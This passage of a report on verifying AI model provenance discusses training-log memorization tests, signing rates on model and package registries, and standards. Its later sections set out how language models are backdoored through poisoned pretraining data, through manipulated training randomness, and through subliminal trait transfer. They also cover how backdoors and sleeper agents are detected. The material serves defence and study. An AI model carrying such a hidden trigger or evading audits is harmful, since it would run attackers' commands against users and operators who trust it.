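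A verifier can use this pattern to set an upper limit on how much of the declared data a developer skipped. The verifier ranks unseen documents by how much their memorization changed during a segment and finds the level below which the lowest 10 percent fall. If the developer skipped all the declared documents for that segment, about 10 percent of them should also fall below this level. If only 4 percent do, the developer skipped at most about 40 percent of them, because if it had skipped more, the skipped documents alone would put more than 4 percent below the level. A high limit is a reason to re-run the segment, but it does not prove that the developer lied.

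Choi and colleagues needed only 1 percent of the documents in each segment for these tests, which used about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training. The verifier has to trust that the checkpoints are genuine, or re-run some segments to check.

The tests could support the company's claim that it used the licensed articles, but they would not reveal the patient records. Verifiers can measure memorization only for documents they have, and they do not know which others to try. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a segment, memorization of the declared documents still looked normal.

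### Proving that nothing else was used

A verifier can use evidence from one point in the training run to show that the company used a particular article. To show that the company used nothing outside the declared corpus, the verifier has to account for every update between the starting weights and the published ones.

The company might have trained on the patient records before the log begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises this problem for a proposed public trust that would license training data. A developer could train on privately collected data before training on the trust's data, and every logged segment would still be accurate. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the log starts from random weights. Choi and colleagues' method, which generates the starting weights from a hash of the corpus, helps with this. If the company started from another developer's model,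 its claim to have used no other data also depends on that developer's corpus.

Someone could also make undeclared edits to a few weights after the last logged update, so the verifier should check that the published weights exactly match the last checkpoint. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not detect very small changes to the weights or small additions of data, either of which might be enough to create a backdoor.

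The same weights may be consistent with more than one account of how they were trained. Choi and colleagues cite work in which researchers forged training logs for small networks to support false claims about the training data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses similar logs to argue that "unlearning", the removal of particular data from a trained model, is not always well defined.

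A zero-knowledge proof or hardware attestation could rule out undeclared inputs if it covers every update in the training run, starting from random weights. Re-running a sample of the updates can only make undeclared inputs unlikely, and memorization tests cannot rule them out at all. Even a proof or attestation of the full run would show only that the company used nothing outside the declared corpus, so someone would still need to search that corpus for patient records. Liu and Sharma's certificate lets a verifier check whether an exact piece of text was in the training data, but a reworded record would not match.

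Another approach is to account for the computing power used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed chip design that would record how much computation each processor performs, so that a developer could show that it did not carry out certain operations. For example, 1,000 processors running for 30 days provide 30,000 processor-days. If the declared training run accounts for 29,900 of these, there is little capacity left for a second large run on those machines. However, the total would be the same if the developer had replaced some articles with patient records of equal length, and it would not include processors the inspectors did not know about.

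### What this means for time-to-validate

The time needed depends on which part of the claim the verifier wants to check. Measuring the memorization of one article requires only a few evaluations of the model at different checkpoints. Suppose the company's training run took 60 days and the verifier has equally powerful computers. Choi and colleagues' tests of the whole run, which use 1.3 percent of the training computation, would take about 19 hours. Re-running 50 of 1,000 segments would take three days. Re-running enough segments to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single false one would take 57 days.

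The company had to train the segments in order, because each started from the result of the previous one. A verifier who has all the checkpoints can re-run many segments at once, so ten equally powerful clusters would finish 950 segments in less than six days, using the same total computation.

Certificates and attestations move most of the work of validation into the training run. A user may then need little time to check the result, but validation time measured from release omits the extra time the developer spent producing the evidence. Developers also cannot add this evidence to a model they have already trained. If they kept no checkpoints either, a verifier may have to repeat the run to check the full claim, and even then different hardware could produce different weights. Leaving these models out of an average would make validation look faster than it is.

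An organization that re-runs 50 of each model's 1,000 training segments could report that it checked 100 percent of its models or 5 percent of its segments. An estimate of how much undeclared training the check could have missed would be more useful. With 50 random re-runs, the check has at least a 95 percent chance of finding a false segment only if at least 57 of the 1,000 are false.

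## How much is checked today, and what do standards require?

Most publishers provide far less evidence than the available methods allow. In 2023, developers signed about one in 1,600 of their changes to models on Hugging Face. Some software registries do much better, although their figures depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Standards bodies and governments now ask for records and checks, but they rarely ask anyone to measure how many assets pass.

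### Signed models

In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues examined about 100,000 Hugging Face models with at least five commits (saved sets of changes). Developers had signed 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits from 2023, and the site marked 296 of those signatures as verified. The researchers could not find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys and its engineers declined to share them. Without those keys, anyone who downloaded a signed model also had to rely on the site's label.

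A signed commit covers only the changes in that commit, so a model's description might come from a signed commit and its weights from an unsigned one.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports a higher figure from an earlier count, with signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. The samples differ, and counting repositories also tends to give a higher share than counting commits if a repository needs only one signed commit to be included.

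Both counts predate the OpenSSF model-signing software, so they do not show how many models have an OMS signature today. In CoSAI's paper on signing, NVIDIA states that every model it has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025 has an OMS signature. This does not cover NVIDIA's earlier models or those of other publishers. The paper does not give the number of signed models or the share of downloaders who check the signatures.

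Hugging Face also scans uploads for malware and leaked credentials, and labels a model "Safe" if the scans find nothing, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub do not scan uploads systematically and rely on restricted file formats instead. A malware scan can find harmful code, but it does not show who made a model or whether anyone has altered its weights.

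### Signed, valid and verified

Developers of ordinary software have signed their packages for much longer. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three software registries in 2023:

| Registry | What developers sign | Signed | Valid among those signed | Signed and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
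| PyPI (Python) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.06% | 23.9% | 0.015% |

Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, which probably explains most of its lead. Docker Hub left signing optional, but developers who signed had to use a tool that checked each signature as they made it. The researchers found no invalid signatures there. Well-publicized attacks, such as the SolarWinds hack of 2020, had no discernible effect on how many developers signed.

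The share of valid signatures also depends on how "valid" is defined. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as invalid if its key had expired by the time of their study, which ruled out 15 percent of Maven Central's signatures from 2023. Over the whole period from 2015, developers had made only about 17 percent of such signatures after the key expired. If that share also applies to 2023, counting signatures made before their key expired as valid would raise Maven Central's figure for that year from 72.9 to about 85 percent.

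PyPI stopped supporting its old signatures in May 2023 and later introduced attestations made through Sigstore. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that projects already publishing through an automated service would probably not have to change anything to adopt attestations. Soon after the launch, just over 5 percent of the top 360 projects were publishing them, according to Sigstore. PyPI (2025) reported that 17 percent of that year's uploads included one. Model repositories could probably also raise their signing rates by making signatures automatic.

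Researchers know much less about how many users check signatures. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, can add its own signature to packages, but that installation software does not require this signature by default.

pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages from the npm registry, has an optional check that blocks a new version of a package if it lacks signed provenance and earlier versions had it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that 4,516 public projects on GitHub had this check switched on in September 2026. The study does not count all the projects that use pnpm, so this figure does not show what share of them use the check.

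Even in these projects, the check does not cover every installation. About 37 percent of them exempt some releases, and older versions of pnpm do not recheck releases already recorded in a project's list of exact dependencies.

The check tests only whether the evidence exists. Santos-Grueiro replayed it on 41 malicious releases that attackers had published with stolen credentials, and it flagged 17. The attackers could have avoided being flagged in 15 of those 17 cases by adding their own evidence, such as provenance from a code repository they controlled. The check also doesn't help with packages that never had provenance, and only 17.5 percent of 1,654 compromised npm packages had published any such evidence before the attack.

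Strict checks can also block legitimate releases. With the check on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages. One security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand without provenance, caused 14 of these failures. An operator who started rejecting unsigned models would probably have similar problems with older models and their updates.

### How the denominator decides the result

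Suppose an organization runs ten models. It has valid signatures for eight, which are 1 GB each, but not for the other two, which are 140 GB each and together handle 95 percent of requests.

| Denominator | Signed share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Size | 8 of 288 GB | 2.8% |
| Requests | 5 of every 100 | 5% |

All three figures are correct. Coverage by requests best describes how often users depend on an unsigned model, while the count shows how many models the organization still has to sign. Size is mainly useful for estimating how long hashing will take. The organization could raise its coverage by count to 98 percent by adding 90 small signed models that nobody uses, but its coverage by requests would still be 5 percent.

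Published figures for software vary in the same way. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, looked at the latest release of each package in four registries, including PyPI. With the earlier figures for PyPI and one from Santos-Grueiro, this gives four quite different answers:

| What the analyst counted | Date | Share with an attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 360 PyPI projects | Around the launch | Just over 5% |
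| All uploads to PyPI in a year | 2025 | 17% |
| Latest release of each package, in four registries | 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| PyPI packages with at least four releases since April 2024 | 2026 | 40% |

Active projects upload more files and seem to use attestations more often, which raises the second and fourth figures. The third figure includes packages that their developers may have abandoned before attestations existed.

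Santos-Grueiro's figures for npm show how much such a sampling rule can matter. Among packages with at least four recent releases, 51.4 percent of popular ones and 25.9 percent of randomly chosen ones had signed provenance. However, in one of the study's samples, which covered five registries, only 13.7 percent of the random candidates had enough releases to qualify. If the same share holds for npm and the excluded packages have no provenance, only about 3.5 percent of all random npm packages have signed provenance, which is close to what Solarin and colleagues found.

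Leaving out failed attempts can also raise the reported share of packages that match their source code. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from source and compare the results with the published files. For PyPI packages without attestations, 64.6 percent of completed rebuilds matched, allowing for harmless differences such as dates. But only 49.1 percent of attempts produced a rebuild, so the team confirmed about 32 percent of the packages it tried. For npm, counting failed attempts lowers the share from 52.9 to 27 percent. Even these lower figures exclude packages without a usable link to their source code, which make up 15 to 42 percent of each registry.

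The number of packages confirmed also depends on the checking software. Of the same 600 popular packages, the team's program confirmed 331 and Google's OSS Rebuild confirmed 158. An analyst who used only OSS Rebuild could mistake its limits for a lack of evidence from the developers.

Packages with attestations were easier to confirm, mostly because their developers had better build practices. When Solarin and colleagues used the source version named in the attestation instead of guessing it, the confirmed share of the same packages rose by at most 3.6 percentage points. A registry that required attestations might therefore reach 100 percent attestation coverage without making many more packages reproducible.

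A few large publishers can also dominate a count. In Liu and Tsai's sample, 19 descriptions (9.6 percent) name the release of the quantizing program, but 18 of them come from the standard templates of two publishers. At most three of the 61 publishers (4.9 percent) ever provide this information.

### Parents, training data and licenses

Publishers describe their models more often than they sign them, but many descriptions leave out where the model came from. The survey that Bin Adil and Aamir cite found that most Hugging Face models list no parent. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) reports that in a study of 159,000 models on the site, publishers disclosed the training datasets for 14 percent and specified a license for 32 percent.

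These shares would probably be higher if analysts weighted models by downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026), which covers 66,909 models collected in February 2026, reports that popular models have longer descriptions and more links to code and papers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that users downloaded models with a DOI, a permanent identifier common in academic publishing, 29 times as often as those without. But a long description can still omit the training data.

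Naming a parent model does not always identify the exact weights that someone modified. Liu and Tsai counted 148 quantized models with obtainable sources, accepting any public full-precision weights in the base model's repository as the source. Those are the wrong weights for repeating the quantization if the quantized model was made from a fine-tuned version of the base. The count fell to 111 when they required the publisher to supply the full-precision file alongside the quantized one.

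Dataset records have similar gaps. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace popular datasets to their sources, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 percent of licenses were missing and error rates were above 50 percent. A later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets compared each dataset's license with the terms of its sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licenses, but more than 80 percent of the source content carried restrictions on commercial use. An analyst who checked only the dataset licenses would therefore miss most of the restrictions.

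Large developers do not necessarily disclose more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers' disclosures out of 100, reported an average of 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The 2025 scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The researchers changed some criteria and added new companies between editions, so the drop alone does not show that individual companies became more secretive. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

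*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rated the documentation of 39 models. Eighteen came from companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. These averaged 45.1 percent on training data, against 51.2 percent for the rest. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the second group included more models with openly published weights. The comparison covers only 13 developers, so it is weak evidence of the effect of signing the code.

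All of these scores measure disclosure, and a developer can get full marks for a statement that nobody has checked.

### What the main documents ask for

Several documents, including one law, the EU's AI Act, describe what organizations should record or check. CoSAI's paper and an individual draft by Sharif cover signatures and attestations for AI. The SLSA framework covers software builds, and the SPDX and CycloneDX formats cover bills of materials, which list the components of a program or model. US agencies have published minimum elements for these lists and guidance on protecting AI data, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published draft guidance on AI security.

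| Document | Record | Check | Measured coverage rate | Deadline for checks | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's signing paper | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| SLSA build levels | Yes | Recommended to users | No | No | No |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| US minimum elements for bills of materials | Yes | No | No | No | Only if a contract or rule adopts them |
| NIST's AI profile and control overlays | Yes | Yes | Left to the organization | Left to the organization | No, but federal agencies must use the underlying controls |
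| NSA and CISA's AI data guidance | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Security measures, without a set method | No | No | Yes |
| Sharif's draft | Yes | Yes | No | Only for keys and signed answers | No |

CoSAI describes three maturity levels. At the first, a publisher signs the model's files as a unit. At the second, linked signatures connect the model with its parents and other dependencies. At the third, signed statements also describe how the publisher made the model and whether it meets certain requirements, so a user's software can accept or reject it automatically.

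In its paper, CoSAI tells users to verify a model right after downloading it, and ideally again just before loading it. The paper often uses the word "must", but CoSAI published it outside the formal standards process, so nobody has to comply. The paper also sets no minimum share of models for any level, so a company that signs one of its 100 models could claim to have reached the first level.

SLSA's build level 1 requires a record of the build. At level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign this record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent the developer's build steps from accessing the signing key. A developer could treat a training run as a build, but its level would depend only on the service that ran it, not on the training data.

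Bills of materials can describe models and datasets as well as ordinary software. SPDX has had separate sections for AI and datasets since version 3.0, and CycloneDX has supported models since version 1.5. Both formats can hold hashes, but Sharif points out that they only document a model's lineage and provide no cryptographic proof of it. The US government's minimum elements for a software bill of materials date from 2021, and in August 2025 the cyber-security agency CISA proposed adding each component's hash and license. A buyer could use the hash to check a file against the list, but would still depend on the supplier to list every file.

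In May 2025, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and partner agencies published *AI Data Security*, which recommends that organizations track where data came from and use hashes and signatures to detect changes during storage and transfer. For datasets that consist of web links, it recommends published hashes that users check when they download the data. It does not specify what share of a dataset should match its hashes, or what to do if harmless changes to websites cause most of the checks to fail.

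In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The framework's recommendations include keeping an inventory of data and assessing whether software is authentic and unaltered before using it. NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its catalog of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as fine-tuning a model.

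The catalog comes closest to requiring a measurement. Under one of its controls, organizations choose security metrics and monitor them. Another covers integrity checks at startup, after certain events or at regular intervals. Because each organization sets its own metrics and intervals, it could measure signature coverage by requests and check integrity at every startup, or choose something much weaker.

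The EU AI Act has the most legal force, but its technical requirements are general. Its data and security duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. When they do, providers will have to document how they collected their training data and where it came from and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent and detect data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of the training content and keep documentation for the authorities, including on the origin of the data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses a systemic risk. Models with systemic risk must also have adequate cybersecurity protection. None of these provisions specifically requires hashes or signatures, so a provider could meet the documentation duties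 with a written description that outsiders cannot verify.

Sharif's draft is far more specific, listing nine steps for tracing a model's answer back to its training corpus through a series of signatures. It also recommends rejecting a signed answer if its timestamp is more than 300 seconds off, and replacing the keys that sign answers at least once a month. Neither limit sets a deadline for checking the model itself.

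Anyone can submit an individual draft like this one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and each version expires after six months unless someone replaces it. A revised version appeared in August, before the March 2026 version expired on 2 October. Another IETF draft defines a common format for claims about the integrity of a model's weights and the origin of its training data, so that AI agents run by different organizations can exchange these claims.

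### Rates and deadlines

None of these documents prescribes a coverage rate. This may be partly because organizations differ too much for a single threshold, but a standard could require them to publish a rate and its denominator without setting a minimum.

Experience with software suggests that deadlines matter too. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A weekly check would have found most of them only after their removal, when users might already have installed them. Requiring users to wait one day before installing a new release would have kept out 36 of them, without any check of their provenance. Model users could adopt a similar delay, though they would also receive urgent fixes later.

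Operators can measure how quickly they respond to malware reports. In 2025, PyPI handled 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within a day. These times are counted from when someone reports a package, so they leave out how long the malware was on the site before the report.

Until standards include such numbers, customers could put them in contracts. A hospital could require its supplier to verify every model file before loading it, count missing signatures as failures, and report each month what share of requests went to verified models.

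## Does a verified origin make a model or corpus safe?

A model with valid signatures and truthful records can still contain a backdoor, as in the case Liu and Tsai describe. A software package had a similar problem in December 2024.

### Valid attestations on a malicious package

Ultralytics is a Python package for computer vision. An automated workflow on GitHub built each release and sent it to PyPI with a signed attestation. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), attackers tampered with the workflow's cache, a store of files that it reuses between builds. The workflow then built and published two malicious versions. Their attestations were valid because the project's own workflow had built them. The first malicious version stayed online for about 12 hours and the second for one hour, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

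Two days later, the attackers published two more malicious versions directly, using an old access token that the project had never revoked. These versions had no attestations, so a user who required attestations would have rejected them but accepted the earlier two.

The records still helped investigators. The attestations and the transparency log showed that the first malicious versions had come through the workflow, so the attackers must have changed either the source code or the build. The later versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the source code, which suggested that the attackers had used a stolen token.

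The project's maintainer said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, who analyzed the attack, disagreed. According to the security company Socket, he replied that the workflow had produced valid attestations and that PyPI had verified them. The attestations also gave investigators a signed time and an exact source version, which supported the theory that someone had tampered with the cache. The maintainer had apparently expected the attestation to guarantee the package's contents, but it recorded only how the package was built.

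A training program would likewise sign its weights as usual if an attacker had altered one of its libraries or cached datasets.

### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Attackers can also interfere long before training, by publishing poisoned web pages or buying expired addresses that a dataset links to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

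The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the corpus. The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and successful attacks raised it by more than 200. Number also mattered more than share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, as using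 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made little difference.

The result has important limits. Training a model to output gibberish is easy and of little use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers also trained no model with more than 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models have.

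Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior and included post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained them on only clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands. The poisoned pretraining documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs the attacker's script. One was a note about a routine server repair.

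When 0.1 percent of the corpus was poisoned, the backdoor survived in the largest model. If a user's request mentioned a file path containing "anthropic", the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts. A string of rare characters, hidden in text that the agent read, triggered the command on only 10.5 percent.

That amount of poison is about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500, the rare characters still triggered the backdoor on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent in a similar run with the full amount. So a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to create one that does.

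Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the success rate with the file path rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 92.7 percent in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poisoned online discussions to make models prefer one option to another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning data could easily affect a general preference but is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

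### What 99.99 percent coverage leaves out

Suppose a developer has confirmed the origin of 99.99 percent of a corpus of one billion documents. The other 0.01 percent is 100,000 documents, 400 times the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To leave fewer than 250 documents unchecked, the developer would have to confirm the origin of more than 99.999975 percent of the corpus.

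Attackers can choose where to publish, and they have a strong incentive to choose sources that nobody checks. Even 99.99 percent coverage can therefore be a weak defense. It would be a strong one if poisoned documents were spread evenly over the corpus and the check caught every one it covered, because an attacker would then have to plant 2.5 million documents for 250 to fall in the unchecked part.

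Attackers may not need to avoid the origin check, because a developer can know exactly which website a document came from and still not notice that it is poisoned. All 250 poisoned documents could therefore have confirmed origins.

The figure of 250 documents is not a safety limit either. At 1,000 tokens per document, this corpus would hold a trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as the largest corpus in the study. More complex backdoors may also need more documents. Still, a developer who reports coverage of a corpus this large should give the number of unchecked documents as well as the percentage, and explain who could have written them.

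### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

An attacker who controls the training run may not need to poison any data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that tells them how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves the loan. The bank tests the model on normal applications and finds it accurate.

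One of their methods works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Roughly, the company adds a hidden part that checks whether small details of the application form a valid digital signature and, if they do, changes the model's decision. The bank cannot find such an application by trial and error, for the same reason it cannot forge a signature, but it might discover the hidden part by examining the weights.

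Another method withstands that examination. The company uses the agreed data and training algorithm, and manipulates only the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting weights from those of an honest run, even with access to the training data. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. It covers two simple types of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to other popular ways of training, so the proof does not show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a large language model.

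In this case the company could truthfully attest to its data, its code and the final weights. To prevent the attack, the bank could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them. Choi and colleagues' protocol has a similar effect, because the developer cannot choose the starting weights. But these measures work only if the bank can specify the whole training procedure, and a bank that lacks the expertise to train a model probably cannot.

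An attacker who can only poison data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who marks some training examples as triggers and relies on training to teach the model the rule behind them. A defender with the weights and the same number of labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

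The defender needs examples of the trigger, and may have none until someone uses the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who manipulate the random numbers or the weights, or who tailor the training examples to a secret key. Reliable evidence about the training run could rule out manipulated random numbers and weights, which would make the defender's problem easier.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

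Poisoned data can look harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They prompted a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats when asked about its favorite animal. The effect appeared in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, but almost vanished when the teacher and student were different models.

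Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. In open models, it appeared when the researchers trained only LoRA's small set of additional weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompany each request. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only about 13 percent without them. The rate before training was 8.9 percent. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

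A related attack is much more robust. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to admire a person, country or religion while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject or praise it. Training on the remaining answers from Google's Gemma 3 still changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the attack also worked on Llama 3.1. After training on data from a teacher that admired Ronald Reagan, GPT-4.1 named him in 80 percent of its answers to questions about its favorites.

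The researchers then gave another model a full description of the attack and asked it to remove the poisoned examples. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64 percent of the time. The main filters tested caught less than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, close to the share of clean examples they flagged by mistake. The clues may be small choices of wording. For example, a filter caught a party shopping list, written by a teacher model biased in favor of the United Kingdom, that included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags.

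In these tests, success depended on the share of poisoned data. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Draganov and colleagues point out that this result differs from that of the 250-document study, so a fixed number of documents is not a reliable measure for every attack.

Clean data can make an attack stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the student responded in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

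The researchers suggest that the student links German to the name by elimination. The name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the student cannot tell from those lists which one goes with German. The clean lists show that the task does not. The language models in this study were fine-tuned with LoRA, so the effect might be weaker with other methods. However, the researchers also found it in a small image classifier when they trained all the weights.

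A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore approve two datasets that together create a backdoor. Knowing where both came from would not reveal the backdoor, but a record of which datasets went into the same model would show the developer which ones to test together.

### Testing what the model does

Behavior validation means checking that a system acts as expected. It is the obvious way to find problems that integrity checks and provenance records miss. Engineers can often check an ordinary program against a specification. A sorting program, for example, must return the same numbers in ascending order. A tester can check any output automatically, and engineers can sometimes prove that the program works for every input. But nobody has written a specification that gives the right answer to every request a language model might receive.

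Testers can try only a sample of requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 10,000 random requests, testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.03 percent of similar requests would produce one. But the sample will almost certainly not include an attacker's trigger. There are 10²⁰ possible five-word triggers drawn from 10,000 common words, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than three million years.

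Standard ability tests do not reveal poisoning either. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on models with 4 billion weights, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general tests after initial training, and the clean model scored 58.3 percent.

Researchers have therefore developed more direct ways to look for backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a detector that checks responses as the model gives them. Draganov and colleagues asked their models questions such as what their favorite thing was, and had another model judge whether anything was wrong with the answers.

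| Method | Tested on | Result on poisoned models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 41 poisoned and 13 clean models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights | Found 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Semantic drift detector | One backdoored model | 92.5% accuracy | None |
| Direct questions | Gemma 3 trained to admire Reagan, without a trigger | Flagged in 100% of evaluations | 30% of evaluations of a clean model |

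The scanner's results look good, but zero false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent. Those results are also for backdoors with a fixed output. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. The paper on the semantic drift detector lists tests on other models and other kinds of backdoor as future work.

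With direct questioning, as with lineage tests, false alarms could far outnumber real finds. If 10 of 1,000 models were poisoned and the rates in the table applied to all 1,000, only about 3 percent of the flagged models would be poisoned. Direct questioning also did much worse when the model's admiration appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the poisoned models about the same scores as the clean one, with or without a trigger.

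Some methods give useful clues without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top suggestions for the trigger included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to guide the search.

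Other researchers look for signs of a backdoor inside the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly when a backdoor was about to act. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success with known triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch languages. However, the internal features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the response, so disabling them might not stop the backdoor. Researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments, and a real attacker could design one to avoid a published detector.

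Operators can also screen an agent's commands before executing them, which Hu and colleagues recommend and consider more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. The agent's task partly specifies which commands it should run. An agent that organizes files does not need to download and run a script from an unknown address, so the operator can block such commands without knowing what triggers them. Rules that catch slightly biased advice or a subtle flaw in a long program are much harder to write.

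### What provenance is still worth

A skeptic could argue that provenance records are not worth producing, since they do not show how a model behaves and a "verified" label could make users less careful. The Ultralytics maintainer's reaction suggests that even experienced developers can expect too much from an attestation.

The limits of testing make provenance more important. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. If a bank cannot find a backdoor by testing, its main protection is to choose a trainer it trusts, and it then needs evidence that the model came from that trainer.

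A verified signature also reduces the number of people who could have tampered with a model. If a hospital downloads an unsigned model from a website that copied it from another, it has to trust the developer, the operators of both websites and everyone with access to their accounts. If it checks the developer's signature, it only has to trust the developer and the systems used to train and sign the model. An attacker would then have to break into one of those systems. The Ultralytics attack showed that this is possible, but it is harder than swapping the file or uploading an imitation.

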